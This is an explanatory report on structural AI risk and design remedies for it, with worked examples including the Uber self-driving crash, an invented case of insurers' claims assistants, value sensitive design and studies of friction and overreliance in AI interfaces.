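# Redesigning affordances as a remedy for structural AI risk

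## Affordances, structural risk and the idea of a design remedy

Redesigning affordances is a proposed way to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does to society. An affordance is what a product makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular user in a particular setting. For example, a large "approve" button makes quick approval easy, and a form that requires a written reason makes it slower. The proposal aims to reduce structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI. This risk would largely remain even if any one of those people behaved better. Critics argue that companies choose their designs under competition, and that competition will undo any change that costs money.

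### Affordances

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. He defined affordances relative to the animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. Donald Norman brought the term into design in 1988 and narrowed it to the possibilities a user can perceive. In his column *Signifiers, Not Affordances*, Norman (2008) complained that the word was widely misused and urged designers to think about visible cues instead.

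Jenny L. Davis's account of affordances is the most useful one here. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, she argues that technologies request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow actions, rather than simply affording them or not. These verbs describe the pressure a design exerts, whatever its designer wanted. The strength of that pressure depends on what the user knows about the product, how skilled the user is, and how far culture and institutions support that person in using it. The same screen can therefore request an action of an experienced employee and demand it of a new one.

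### Structural risk

Much of the early writing on AI policy divided the dangers into accidents and misuse. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, though the chain of causes is often much longer. Their example is the European railway system of 1914, which ran as intended and was not misused. Its interlocking schedules forced states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the First World War and to widen it.

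Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI shapes incentives, and their most developed example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI lets one state track and destroy another's missiles and submarines, the threatened state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are purely defensive. The war that follows might involve no AI. Incentives also shape AI, because a company or army that fears falling behind will accept a riskier system for speed or performance. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later added feedback loops as a separate category, arguing that the interaction between these two effects is often the main danger.

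The accident view of AI risk assumes that a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, and the misuse view assumes that stopping a criminal would have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view starts from the assumption that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same if one agent changed their behaviour. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. This report uses the term "one-agent test" for the question of whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk.

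A simple way to test whether a risk is structural is to change the conduct of one person or firm, keep everything else the same, and see how much of the risk remains.

The test's result is more often a matter of degree than a yes or no. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate class of risks, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. On their view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can ask how much the incentives contribute to a particular harm, and how much changing them would reduce it.

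### The disabled brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of incentives shaping AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

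Nine months after that article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave a more complicated account. The car had two emergency-braking systems. Volvo's factory system shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank commands from two sources. Uber's software could brake, but it waited one second after registering an emergency so that it could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber said it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

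Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her tracking history at each change, so it registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second delay used up most of the remaining time. Volvo later simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that the absence of Volvo's braking system mattered a good deal.

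Neither company's explanation mentions competitors. The evidence for competitive pressure comes mostly from Business Insider, whose reporters interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal documents. The unit's leaders, who lagged behind rivals such as Waymo, were planning a demonstration ride for the new chief executive. A product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve by itself. They said a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also give a smoother ride.

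Uber had also weakened the human safeguard. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, the company cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. According to Business Insider, this let the unit log more miles without hiring twice the staff. The only operator in the car that night was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

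The record therefore supports the general claim that pressure to show progress shaped the car's design better than it supports the specific story that engineers disabled a braking system to beat their rivals. It also only partly fits the one-agent test. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber later made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software drove, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk. One firm thus made its product safer by changing it, but no braking system removes the pressure to log miles and impress superiors.

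Clarke and Whittlestone describe the crash as partly an accident and partly structural. A commenter on their post thought this was too lenient, because the engineers almost certainly knew they were making the car less safe.

### Five insurers

An invented case shows the structural part more clearly. Five insurers compete for the same home-insurance customers. Each buys an AI assistant that reads the policy, the photographs of the damage and the claimant's account, then drafts a decision to pay or refuse the claim and a letter giving reasons. A human claims handler must approve every draft before it goes out.

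At first the handlers read each file and correct the draft now and then. But the drafts are usually right, the approve button sits just beneath the text, and correcting a draft means opening the full file in another window and typing a justification. After some months most handlers approve most drafts in seconds. One insurer notices that it needs fewer handlers, cuts staff and lowers its premiums. The other four start losing customers and cut staff to match. Handlers who still want to read the files no longer have time.

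In Davis's terms, the screen always encouraged approval and discouraged checking. After the cuts it comes close to demanding approval, although nobody has changed its design. Some drafts are wrong, most often when the house or the loss is unusual, and the claimants receive a confidently worded refusal that nobody has really considered. A few appeal, and others pay for the new roof themselves.

This is not an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because the assistant works as its supplier described, and the supplier warned that some drafts will be wrong and that a person should check them. It isn't misuse either, because the handlers follow the procedure and no manager wants to cheat a claimant. But that doesn't make everyone blameless. The commenter who objected to the word "accident" for the Uber crash points out that the law has several grades between intent and accident, including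 recklessness and negligence. An executive who knows that handlers approve drafts in seconds and cuts staff anyway might well fall under one of them.

Blaming that executive would change little, though, as the one-agent test shows. If one handler decides to read every file, she falls behind, and the claims she does not reach go to her colleagues. If one insurer keeps its full staff, its claimants fare better for a while, but its costs stay above its rivals', customers who compare premiums gradually leave, and a growing share of claims goes to the four firms that approve in seconds. Replacing a callous executive with a kind one has the same result. The loss of staff also reinforces itself, as Kilian describes, because the people who leave are the ones who knew how to judge a claim without a draft, and each departure makes it harder for any insurer to go back.

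### The puzzle

A designer would quickly see ways to improve these insurers' systems, such as having the screen show the file before the draft or making refusals slower to approve than payments. Such changes act on one product and the people who use it, while structural risk is by definition what remains when one product or one person changes. Local design changes therefore seem unable to remedy structural risk.

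The definition leaves more room than that, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test holds everyone but a single agent fixed, and a design can alter the behaviour of thousands of agents on the same day. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, cites a British example in which participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points when workplace pensions switched from opt-in to opt-out. If all five insurers bought their assistant from the same supplier, one new screen could slow every handler in the market. And if AI shapes incentives, redesigning it should change those incentives.

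The problem with a design remedy is that if incentives shape AI, they also shape which screen the supplier sells and which one insurers will pay for. In the British pension case, the state had obliged employers to make the switch, so no firm could gain by holding out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves doubt that technical changes are enough unless the pressures behind them also change, and they look to regulation and legal liability, which bind all actors, to change those pressures.

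There are five positions on this difficulty. In value sensitive design, designers identify everyone a system affects, claimants as well as handlers, and turn their values into requirements while the system is still being built. Friction by design means deliberately adding delays, extra steps or limits to a product, so that a handler cannot approve a refusal in two seconds. Mediation-aware design draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea that technologies change how their users see the world and what they value. Designers who follow it try to foresee such changes, for example that handlers may stop regarding judgement as part of their job. The incentive objection is that competition determines which designs are used, so an insurer that adopts any of these protections will be at a competitive disadvantage and eventually drop it. Supporters of compulsory design accept much of that objection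 but reply that a law can require the same protection of all five insurers at once.

Two questions of fact divide these positions. The first is whether design changes that work on individual users also change outcomes across a society. If handlers read more carefully in a trial, wrongful refusals may or may not fall across the market. The case for the three design methods and the case for compulsory design both depend on the answer being yes, because a law requiring everyone to use an ineffective screen would not help. The second question is whether firms keep protective designs that reduce their speed, revenue or number of users. The incentive objection assumes that they don't, and a firm that had kept such a design for years without a legal requirement would be evidence against it.

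## Value sensitive design: choosing the values before the product is built

Value sensitive design starts before anyone has drawn a screen, earlier than an improvement such as moving the approve button on the insurers' claims assistant. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed the method since the 1990s, on projects that include web browsers, heart implants and city planning software. Other researchers have adapted it to AI.

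In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They argue for considering values early because every product makes some values easier to realise than others, whether or not anybody discussed them. An online office calendar that displays each person's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account but leaves them little privacy. Friedman and colleagues don't claim that design settles everything, since people also use screwdrivers to pry things open and dig up weeds. But a screwdriver makes a poor ladle, so design still limits what people can do with a product, however good their intentions.

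### Three kinds of investigation

An early trial of the method concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer to recognise it later. The value at stake was informed consent, so the researchers first worked out what it would mean online, a step they call a conceptual investigation. They drew on the rules that protect people in experiments to arrive at five criteria: the site discloses the likely benefits and harms, the user understands them, nobody coerces her, she is capable of deciding, and she has a clear chance to agree, refuse or withdraw later.

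A technical investigation examines the product itself. The team compared successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 against the five criteria. Over that period, cookies became more visible and users gained more ways to refuse them. But in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user, so most of the improvements helped only people who already knew there were cookies to refuse. The researchers then modified Mozilla, an open-source browser, by adding a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Clicking a cookie opened its controls.

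Empirical investigations study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. Here, tests of early versions changed the researchers' idea of consent. Users who are constantly asked about trivial cookies start to accept or refuse by rote, and no longer pay attention when an important question comes. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The claims handlers who approve drafts in seconds are in much the same state, and just giving them more boxes to tick would probably make it worse.

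The project showed that a browser could support consent better than the commercial ones did, but not that browser makers would want to provide that support. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes the result as a Mozilla plug-in, so it helped the people who chose to install it.

### People who never use the product

Designers tend to consult the people who will buy or operate a product. Friedman and colleagues call anyone who interacts with a system a direct stakeholder, and anyone else it affects an indirect stakeholder. They illustrate the neglect of indirect stakeholders with computerised medical records, which designers have often built around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little thought for patients' privacy.

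In one value sensitive design project, researchers put large screens in university offices and streamed a live view of the plaza outside, to see whether it would give office workers some of the benefits of a window. The people crossing the plaza did not know they were being shown. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 at length. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the viewers were nearby or in Tokyo, and whether one person was watching or millions. The researchers would not have found this difference if they had studied only the office workers' health and mood.

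In the insurance case, the handlers are direct stakeholders. The claimants are indirect stakeholders, as are the handlers who lose their jobs and the roofers who wait for payment. Since almost any system affects almost everyone a little, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. Claimants are strongly affected, and a designer who had listed them at the outset would have had to ask how a wrongful refusal would affect them before deciding where to put the approve button.

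Once stakeholders have given their views, designers can narrow the options using the method of value dams and flows. They first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (a dam), then favour the remaining options that many people like (a flow). Researchers working on the security of heart implants used this method after showing patients rough models of possible protections, including a bracelet engraved with the device's password and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They dropped the approaches that patients found objectionable, however secure they might have been.

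Current practice sets the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10 per cent, though Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open research question. The result depends heavily on who is in the sample. Suppose the supplier asks 95 handlers and five claimants whether the assistant should send out refusals automatically. If all five claimants strongly object and no handler does, the objections come to 5 per cent, which is too few to block the option. Counting each group separately would block it. The method can give weight to people who never use a product, but only if the designer sets up the count to do so.

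### From fairness to a testable screen

"Claimants want to be treated fairly" is still too vague to build from. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy to make such statements specific. The top level is a value, such as fairness. The middle level consists of norms, which state what respecting the value means in a particular setting. The bottom level consists of design requirements specific enough for an engineer to meet or fail.

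Before writing any norms, the designer has to decide which conception of the value she means. Van de Poel (2024) illustrates this with privacy in *Design for values*. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs an interface through which users decide who sees what. Fairness to claimants is also ambiguous. It could mean that the insurer treats similar claims alike, a standard that an assistant might meet fairly well by refusing every unusual claim. Or it could mean that each claimant gets a real hearing and that no group of claimants bears more than its due share of the errors. The table follows the second conception, and its norms, requirements and thresholds are invented.

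| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone weighs the evidence for paying before a refusal goes out | The photographs, the claimant's account and the policy clause appear beside every drafted refusal, in the same window | In a trial with planted errors, handlers catch at least eight in ten wrongful refusals |
| Correcting a draft is no harder than approving it | Correcting a refusal takes no more clicks or typing than approving it | Observers time both actions over a normal working day |
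| Unusual houses and losses do not bear more of the errors | The screen marks claims that differ from those on which the supplier trained the assistant | Handlers catch errors in marked claims as often as in ordinary ones |
| The claimant can contest the reasons | The letter gives the deciding clause and evidence, and the steps for an appeal | At least eight in ten test readers can explain why the claim failed and what they could send in reply |

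IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, describes the move between layers of this hierarchy as translation. The lower layers cannot be deduced from the higher ones, so another designer could translate fairness into quite different norms. But she would have to write them down, and a claimants' group that thinks eight in ten is too low could then object to that number, which is easier than objecting to a general promise of fairness.

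Van de Poel points out that one can also read a hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what each feature is for. On the insurers' existing screen, the handy approve button and the file in another window both help keep handling times short, which keeps costs low. The screen can embody a ranking of cost above fairness even if nobody at the supplier ever made that ranking.

Cost is a legitimate value too, and most claimants also pay premiums. Van de Poel writes that designers can handle such conflicts by looking for the best overall trade-off, setting a minimum for each value, reinterpreting the values so that their requirements no longer clash, or inventing something new. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts his example of inventing something new. Dutch engineers had planned to close off the Oosterschelde estuary with a dam, but fishermen and environmental organisations objected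 because the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. The engineers instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. A modest equivalent for the claims assistant would be to keep quick approval for payments and apply the stricter requirements only to refusals.

The right-hand column is the weak point. Van de Poel writes that designers currently have no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values they intended. He also finds few good examples of teams addressing several values throughout a design process, followed by a systematic evaluation of the result. This is a serious gap for a method on which Friedman and colleagues could already find over 3,500 works on Google Scholar in 2017. The insurance case suggests one reason why such checks are hard. Handlers may well catch eight errors in ten during a trial that gives them ten minutes for each file, but in the office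 they have a fraction of that time, and the supplier does not decide how many handlers an insurer employs.

### Systems that change after release

A test before release is less informative when the product is built with machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) note in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that people may not understand how such a system learned its behaviour, which makes it harder to design for transparency and accountability. They also warn that the system may adapt in ways that undo the values its designers built in.

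The chatbot Tay is an extreme case. Microsoft released it on Twitter to learn how other users talk. As Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) recount in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, a coordinated group of trolls fed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The claims assistant could go wrong less noticeably. If the supplier periodically retrains it on past decisions, and handlers have approved nearly every draft, it learns from its own mistakes as if they were correct decisions. A model that is never retrained can also become unfair when conditions change, for instance when a new kind of roof or storm produces damage unlike anything in its training data.

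Umbrello and van de Poel respond with three changes to the method. They adopt norms from existing work on AI for social good, such as the rule that developers should state falsifiable requirements and then release a system in small steps. They ask designers to consider values that a system should promote as well as those it should not violate. They also extend the process over the system's whole life, so that developers keep monitoring it after release and redesign it when unwanted effects appear. For the claims assistant, this would mean repeating the planted-error test every few months and comparing wrongful refusals across types of house. Developers would have to fund this work for as long as the system is in use, not only during the initial design.

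In 2021 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard that turns some of this work into a formal procedure for addressing ethical concerns during system design. A team that follows it describes how people will use the system and in what setting, identifies the values of the people affected, ranks those values, derives requirements from them and keeps a record that others can inspect. The standard covers only the process and gives no specific guidance on how to make an algorithm fair, so two teams could follow it and build very different claims assistants. Compliance is useful evidence that a team asked the right questions, but it does not show a claimant that the team answered them well.

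Developers can also use "responsible AI" toolkits, which are collections of checklists, cards and exercises. In a set of workshops, 17 AI researchers examined how far such toolkits incorporate value sensitive design and how well they help people collaborate and learn. The values in responsible AI and value sensitive design matched closely, which suggests that AI developers already have the vocabulary to discuss values. But the researchers were a small and sympathetic group, and agreeing on a list of values does not ensure that a product respects them.

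### Who ranks the values?

Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design has no ethical theory behind it. She objected that if a value is whatever people consider important, designers cannot tell a moral value from a mere preference. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later made a similar point and proposed that practitioners add their own ethical theory, specific enough to guide decisions. The method's origins may explain the gap, since Brey (2009) describes it as an approach within computer science rather than ethics.

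The insurance case illustrates the difficulty. Handlers want a screen that doesn't slow them down, policyholders want low premiums, and claimants want someone to read their file. A survey would record all three wishes accurately, but the designer would still have to decide which should give way.

Van de Poel accepts part of this criticism. He notes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that does not make discrimination valuable, so designers have to examine what stakeholders say they want. But he doesn't think the method should commit to one moral theory, because designers work among people who disagree about morality. He also notes that other critics seem to make the opposite complaint, that the method assumes too many universal values. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports using more than one moral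 theory for a different reason. It compares what designers notice when they apply different ethical theories to a technology, and concludes that each encourages a different perspective.

Friedman's group has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. When the researchers worked on UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how a city will grow under different policies, they committed in advance to fairness, accountability and democracy. They treated everything else, from walkable streets to room for business expansion, as open to disagreement among residents, and built the program so that each side could look up the indicators it cared about. Friedman's later work commits the method as a whole to human well-being, justice and dignity.

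These commitments are enough to reject a request for a discriminatory assistant, but they don't settle how large an increase in premiums a more careful reading of refusals would justify. For such cases, Van de Poel suggests deliberation, in which people may agree on a requirement while disagreeing about the reasons for it. He warns that a negotiated compromise can simply reflect the views of the most powerful parties. In the insurance case, the insurer is paying for the software, and the people whose claims it will wrongly refuse next year don't yet know that they will be affected.

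### Can software contain a value?

Johnson and Verdicchio raise a more basic objection. They argue that nobody can embed a value in code, and that people attribute values to a system because of what it does once it is running among other people and institutions. Their example is a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of how a social network distributed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. Fewer women than men saw it. Companies selling consumer products compete hard to reach younger women, which makes it more expensive to show them advertisements, and the algorithm was optimising for cost-effectiveness. The disparity came from an auction among advertisers, so an engineer would not have found prejudice against women in the code.

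This is an unusually clear case of a structural cause, because the outcome depended on what unrelated advertisers were willing to pay. It gives good reason to doubt that careful attention to one product's code will remove a bias. Johnson and Verdicchio criticise van de Poel in particular for describing AI design as a loop in which developers revise the system until it embodies the intended values. They think the loop leaves out everyone except the developers.

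The defenders have a reasonable answer. Van de Poel distinguishes the values that a design embodies from those that people realise by using it, and he grants that the two can differ. Friedman and colleagues have always held that values arise from the interaction between a product's features and its users' goals, and they treat rules and organisations as things to design. One team that applied value dams and flows to a software company's internal knowledge-sharing system chose the company's policies for using the system along with its features. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can help, provided it involves much more than rewriting code. Both sides could therefore agree that the claims screen and the number of handlers are part of the same design problem.

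The rest of the objection is practical. The supplier controls the screen but the insurer controls the staffing, so the same assistant could lead to fair treatment of claimants at a company that gives its handlers time to read and unfair treatment at one that doesn't.

### Who would commission it?

Umbrello (2022), in *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design*, gives companies a reason to use the method. He argues that moral and economic values strengthen each other when designers are creative, and that neither has to come at the expense of the other. He recommends that firms start with the Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts from Friedman's group, because they are cheap and many of the exercises take under three minutes. He concedes that the more thorough methods need specialised training, which may put off firms that already hesitate to change. The claims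 assistant would mostly need these more thorough methods, including interviews with claimants, trials with planted errors and monitoring after release.

His main example of profit and safety going together is the Swedish car industry, in which Volvo became a leader in safety. But in his account, manufacturers developed the new technology to meet the strict requirements of Sweden's zero-tolerance policy on road accidents. The example shows that a safer design can be profitable when the state requires it, but it is weaker evidence that a firm would choose such a design if its rivals didn't have to.

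Friedman and colleagues acknowledge more openly that human values may conflict with economic objectives and power, and they list economic incentives among the subjects an empirical investigation can study. They also think the method is useful in such conflicts, because a worked-out alternative gives citizens, advocacy groups and staff a better reply to anyone who claims that a harmful design was "the only reasonable choice". An insurance regulator could use the table above this way.

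But someone has to commission the alternative. A designer who studied the five insurers would soon find that their managers reward fast handling, and she could report it. The method gives her no authority to change this, and it does not explain why an insurer that is losing customers to cheaper rivals would pay for her study.

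## Friction by design: making some actions slower on purpose

Suppose one of the five insurers does pay for a value sensitive study, and its supplier now has to stop handlers from approving refusals in two seconds. The most direct way is to add friction that makes approval slower. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers traditionally used "friction" to criticize cluttered screens and slow systems that waste the user's attention.

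### What people lose when nothing takes effort

The law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued in their 2018 book *Re-Engineering Humanity* that the habit of removing effort has gone too far. Frischmann later developed the argument with Susan Benesch of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), which lists the rules they think guide most digital products: maximise efficiency, connect everything seamlessly, increase speed and scale, and eliminate friction. Each rule sounds sensible, but they think each harms society in ways that are easy to miss.

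Their main example is the online contract. A user who clicks "I agree" enters a binding agreement with almost no effort. Reading the terms would waste her time, because she can't change them and every new app or television comes with its own. It is therefore rational to click without reading each time. But contract law assumes that both parties made a decision, and people who click "I agree" hundreds of times a year get used to clicking on cue.

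Frischmann and Benesch think infinite scrolling removes the moment when a user might have decided to stop, because it loads new posts before she reaches the bottom of the page. Friction gives people time to reconsider, which the two believe is how people form their own tastes and beliefs. Trust between people also takes work to build and keep up, and someone who never has to do that work ends up trusting strangers blindly.

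Frischmann and Selinger compare the problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person has good reason to use a shared resource a little more and together they ruin it. The risk is structural in this report's sense because users welcome each shortcut, no single app destroys anyone's ability to deliberate, and a firm that made its own product require effort again would leave the rest of the user's day unchanged.

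Frischmann and Benesch support their case mostly with examples. They claim that one-click "likes" lead people to write for the approval of strangers, but acknowledge that this still needs testing. They also say that anyone who thinks friction harms innovation should measure the harm instead of assuming it. That is fair, but the same demand applies to the claim that effortless products wear down people's capacity to think. They don't want friction everywhere, and they accept that too much of it online would bring the digital economy to a halt.

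### A means to something else

Frischmann used to write "friction-by-design" until Paul Ohm, another legal scholar, persuaded him that the phrase would mislead people who knew "privacy by design" and "security by design". The first word in those phrases names the goal, and friction should not be a goal. Frischmann and Benesch therefore prefer "friction-in-design", and they propose six parameters for describing any use of it. The table uses these to describe the speed bump, their own example, and an "answer-first" step in the claims assistant. When the assistant has drafted a refusal, the screen shows the handler the file but holds back the draft until she has recorded whether she would pay the claim.

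| Parameter | Speed bump | Answer-first step |
|---|---|---|
| Type of friction | A raised strip jolts the car and may damage it | The screen withholds the draft, at a cost of some minutes and some thought |
| Direct effect on the person | Drivers slow down or take another street | The handler reads the file and forms a view, or presses either button to reach the draft |
| Architectural design | Height, width, curve and colour of the bump, and any warning signs | Photographs, claimant's account and policy clause in one window, with "pay" and "refuse" buttons of equal size |
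| Purpose | Fewer injuries and less through traffic | Fewer wrongful refusals |
| Scope of application | Always on, for every vehicle | Drafted refusals only |
| Governance | State and local governments decide, often after traffic studies and consultation | The supplier builds the step, the insurer can switch it off, and claimants have no say |

Frischmann and Benesch cite research from many countries showing that speed bumps reduce both speeds and pedestrian injuries. One reason is probably that a bump jolts a car harder the faster it is going, so a careful driver hardly notices it. The answer-first step lacks this property. A careful handler spends several minutes on it, while a careless one gets past it with a single click, so it places the greatest burden on the people who need it least.

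Even speed bumps burden some people more than others. Frischmann and Benesch quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's observation that a bump is harder on cars with cheap shock absorbers and on cyclists who weren't speeding, and that it delays ambulances. A designer can use the scope row of the table to exempt urgent cases like the ambulance. A family with no roof needs its payment quickly, so the step doesn't apply to payments.

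Filling in the purpose and governance rows also guards against assuming that friction protects people, since companies use it for their own ends too. Frischmann's example is the iPhone's location setting, where one tap turned tracking on, but turning it off took a tap, a warning and a second tap on red text. The insurers' original screen already had friction of this kind, and all of it slowed the correction of drafts, the action that protects claimants.

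### Where the effort goes

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers and found that most used one of three mechanisms. Some elicit the user's contribution by requiring words, reasons or a judgement that the product would not normally require. Others restrict access by delaying or hiding something the user could otherwise have at once. The third group reshapes the system's output so that the user has to do more with it herself.

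Chen and Gero built two chatbot interfaces for each mechanism, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also tried and dropped designs that only got in the way, including one that made the text shake. The table's last column gives the average rise in users' sense that the writing was their own, measured on a five-point scale against an ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.00.

| Mechanism | Interface | What it did | Rise in ownership |
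|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting contribution | Think Multiplier | Required prompts of at least 20 words and kept replies to about half the prompt's length | 1.92 |
| Eliciting contribution | User Echo | Made users draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 |
| Restricting access | Hold Reveal | Showed the reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 |
| Restricting access | Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time and disabled copying | 1.21 |
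| Reshaping output | Less is More | Gave one sentence per turn | 1.38 |
| Reshaping output | Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 2.25 |

Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words in a session of about an hour. They wrote one paragraph with each of the six interfaces, one with the ordinary chatbot, and one without AI. After each paragraph they rated their workload and their sense of ownership. Later they did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, wrote down what they remembered of their paragraphs, and tried to pick out their own sentences among imitations.

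All six friction interfaces increased workload, time spent and people's sense of ownership. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes. For a paragraph this short, every friction interface took longer on average than writing with no AI, which more than cancelled the time the chatbot saved.

The effects on memory were more selective. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's recall of their own text averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 when they wrote alone. Elenchus raised recall by 0.40. Every interface except User Echo improved recall significantly, but only Elenchus and Less is More helped people recognise their own sentences. Those two never gave users a finished paragraph to copy, whereas User Echo did once they had typed their first thoughts. Chen and Gero tentatively suggest that an initial contribution may not be enough,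 and that friction may have to keep people involved when they use the AI's text. The answer-first step could have the same weakness, because a handler might record a provisional view and then forget it as soon as the confident draft appears.

Some participants got around the constraints. One padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in. Others complied but spent their effort on the interface. A participant who used the two access-restricting designs described being so occupied with coping when the text vanished that they developed no ideas. Xu and colleagues describe this problem with terms from educational psychology, separating extraneous load, which uses up attention without serving the task, from germane load, which goes into understanding it. They recommend germane load, for example by having several AI systems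 present conflicting arguments that the user must judge between. Their article is a perspective piece and reports no user experiment on that proposal.

The distinction is also hard to apply in advance, because the same friction can help one person and hinder another. Elenchus's questions helped people who had not yet made up their minds, but they were just an obstacle for one participant who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information. Many participants said they would like to switch friction on and off to suit the task. That would suit a writer who wants the friction, but a handler with a queue of files would presumably switch it off.

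Chen and Gero measured involvement but not accuracy. A handler can remember a mistaken paragraph perfectly and feel that it is entirely her own, but a claimant cares mainly about whether she notices the mistake.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgement or a check would have caught an error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A handler who distrusts the assistant may still approve its drafts because she has no time to check them. The paper lists frictionless interfaces and organisations that treat AI as authoritative among the causes. It also warns that when several organisations in a sector buy the same system, shared overreliance can amplify the system's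 failures. The five insurers would face this risk if they all used one supplier.

Cognitive forcing is friction that makes a person think or decide before seeing or accepting an AI system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a hasty conclusion. They thought it was unrealistic to expect people to spot a system's bad reasons by reading its explanations, as developers had first hoped. Weighing every explanation is hard work, so people form a general impression of whether the AI is any good and then follow it or ignore it. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

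The experiment had 199 participants, recruited online, and sessions lasted about 15 minutes. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, identifying the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a figure for the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it.

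When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people with the ordinary displays followed it 64 per cent of the time. Forcing cut this to 48 per cent and raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent. But people working without AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

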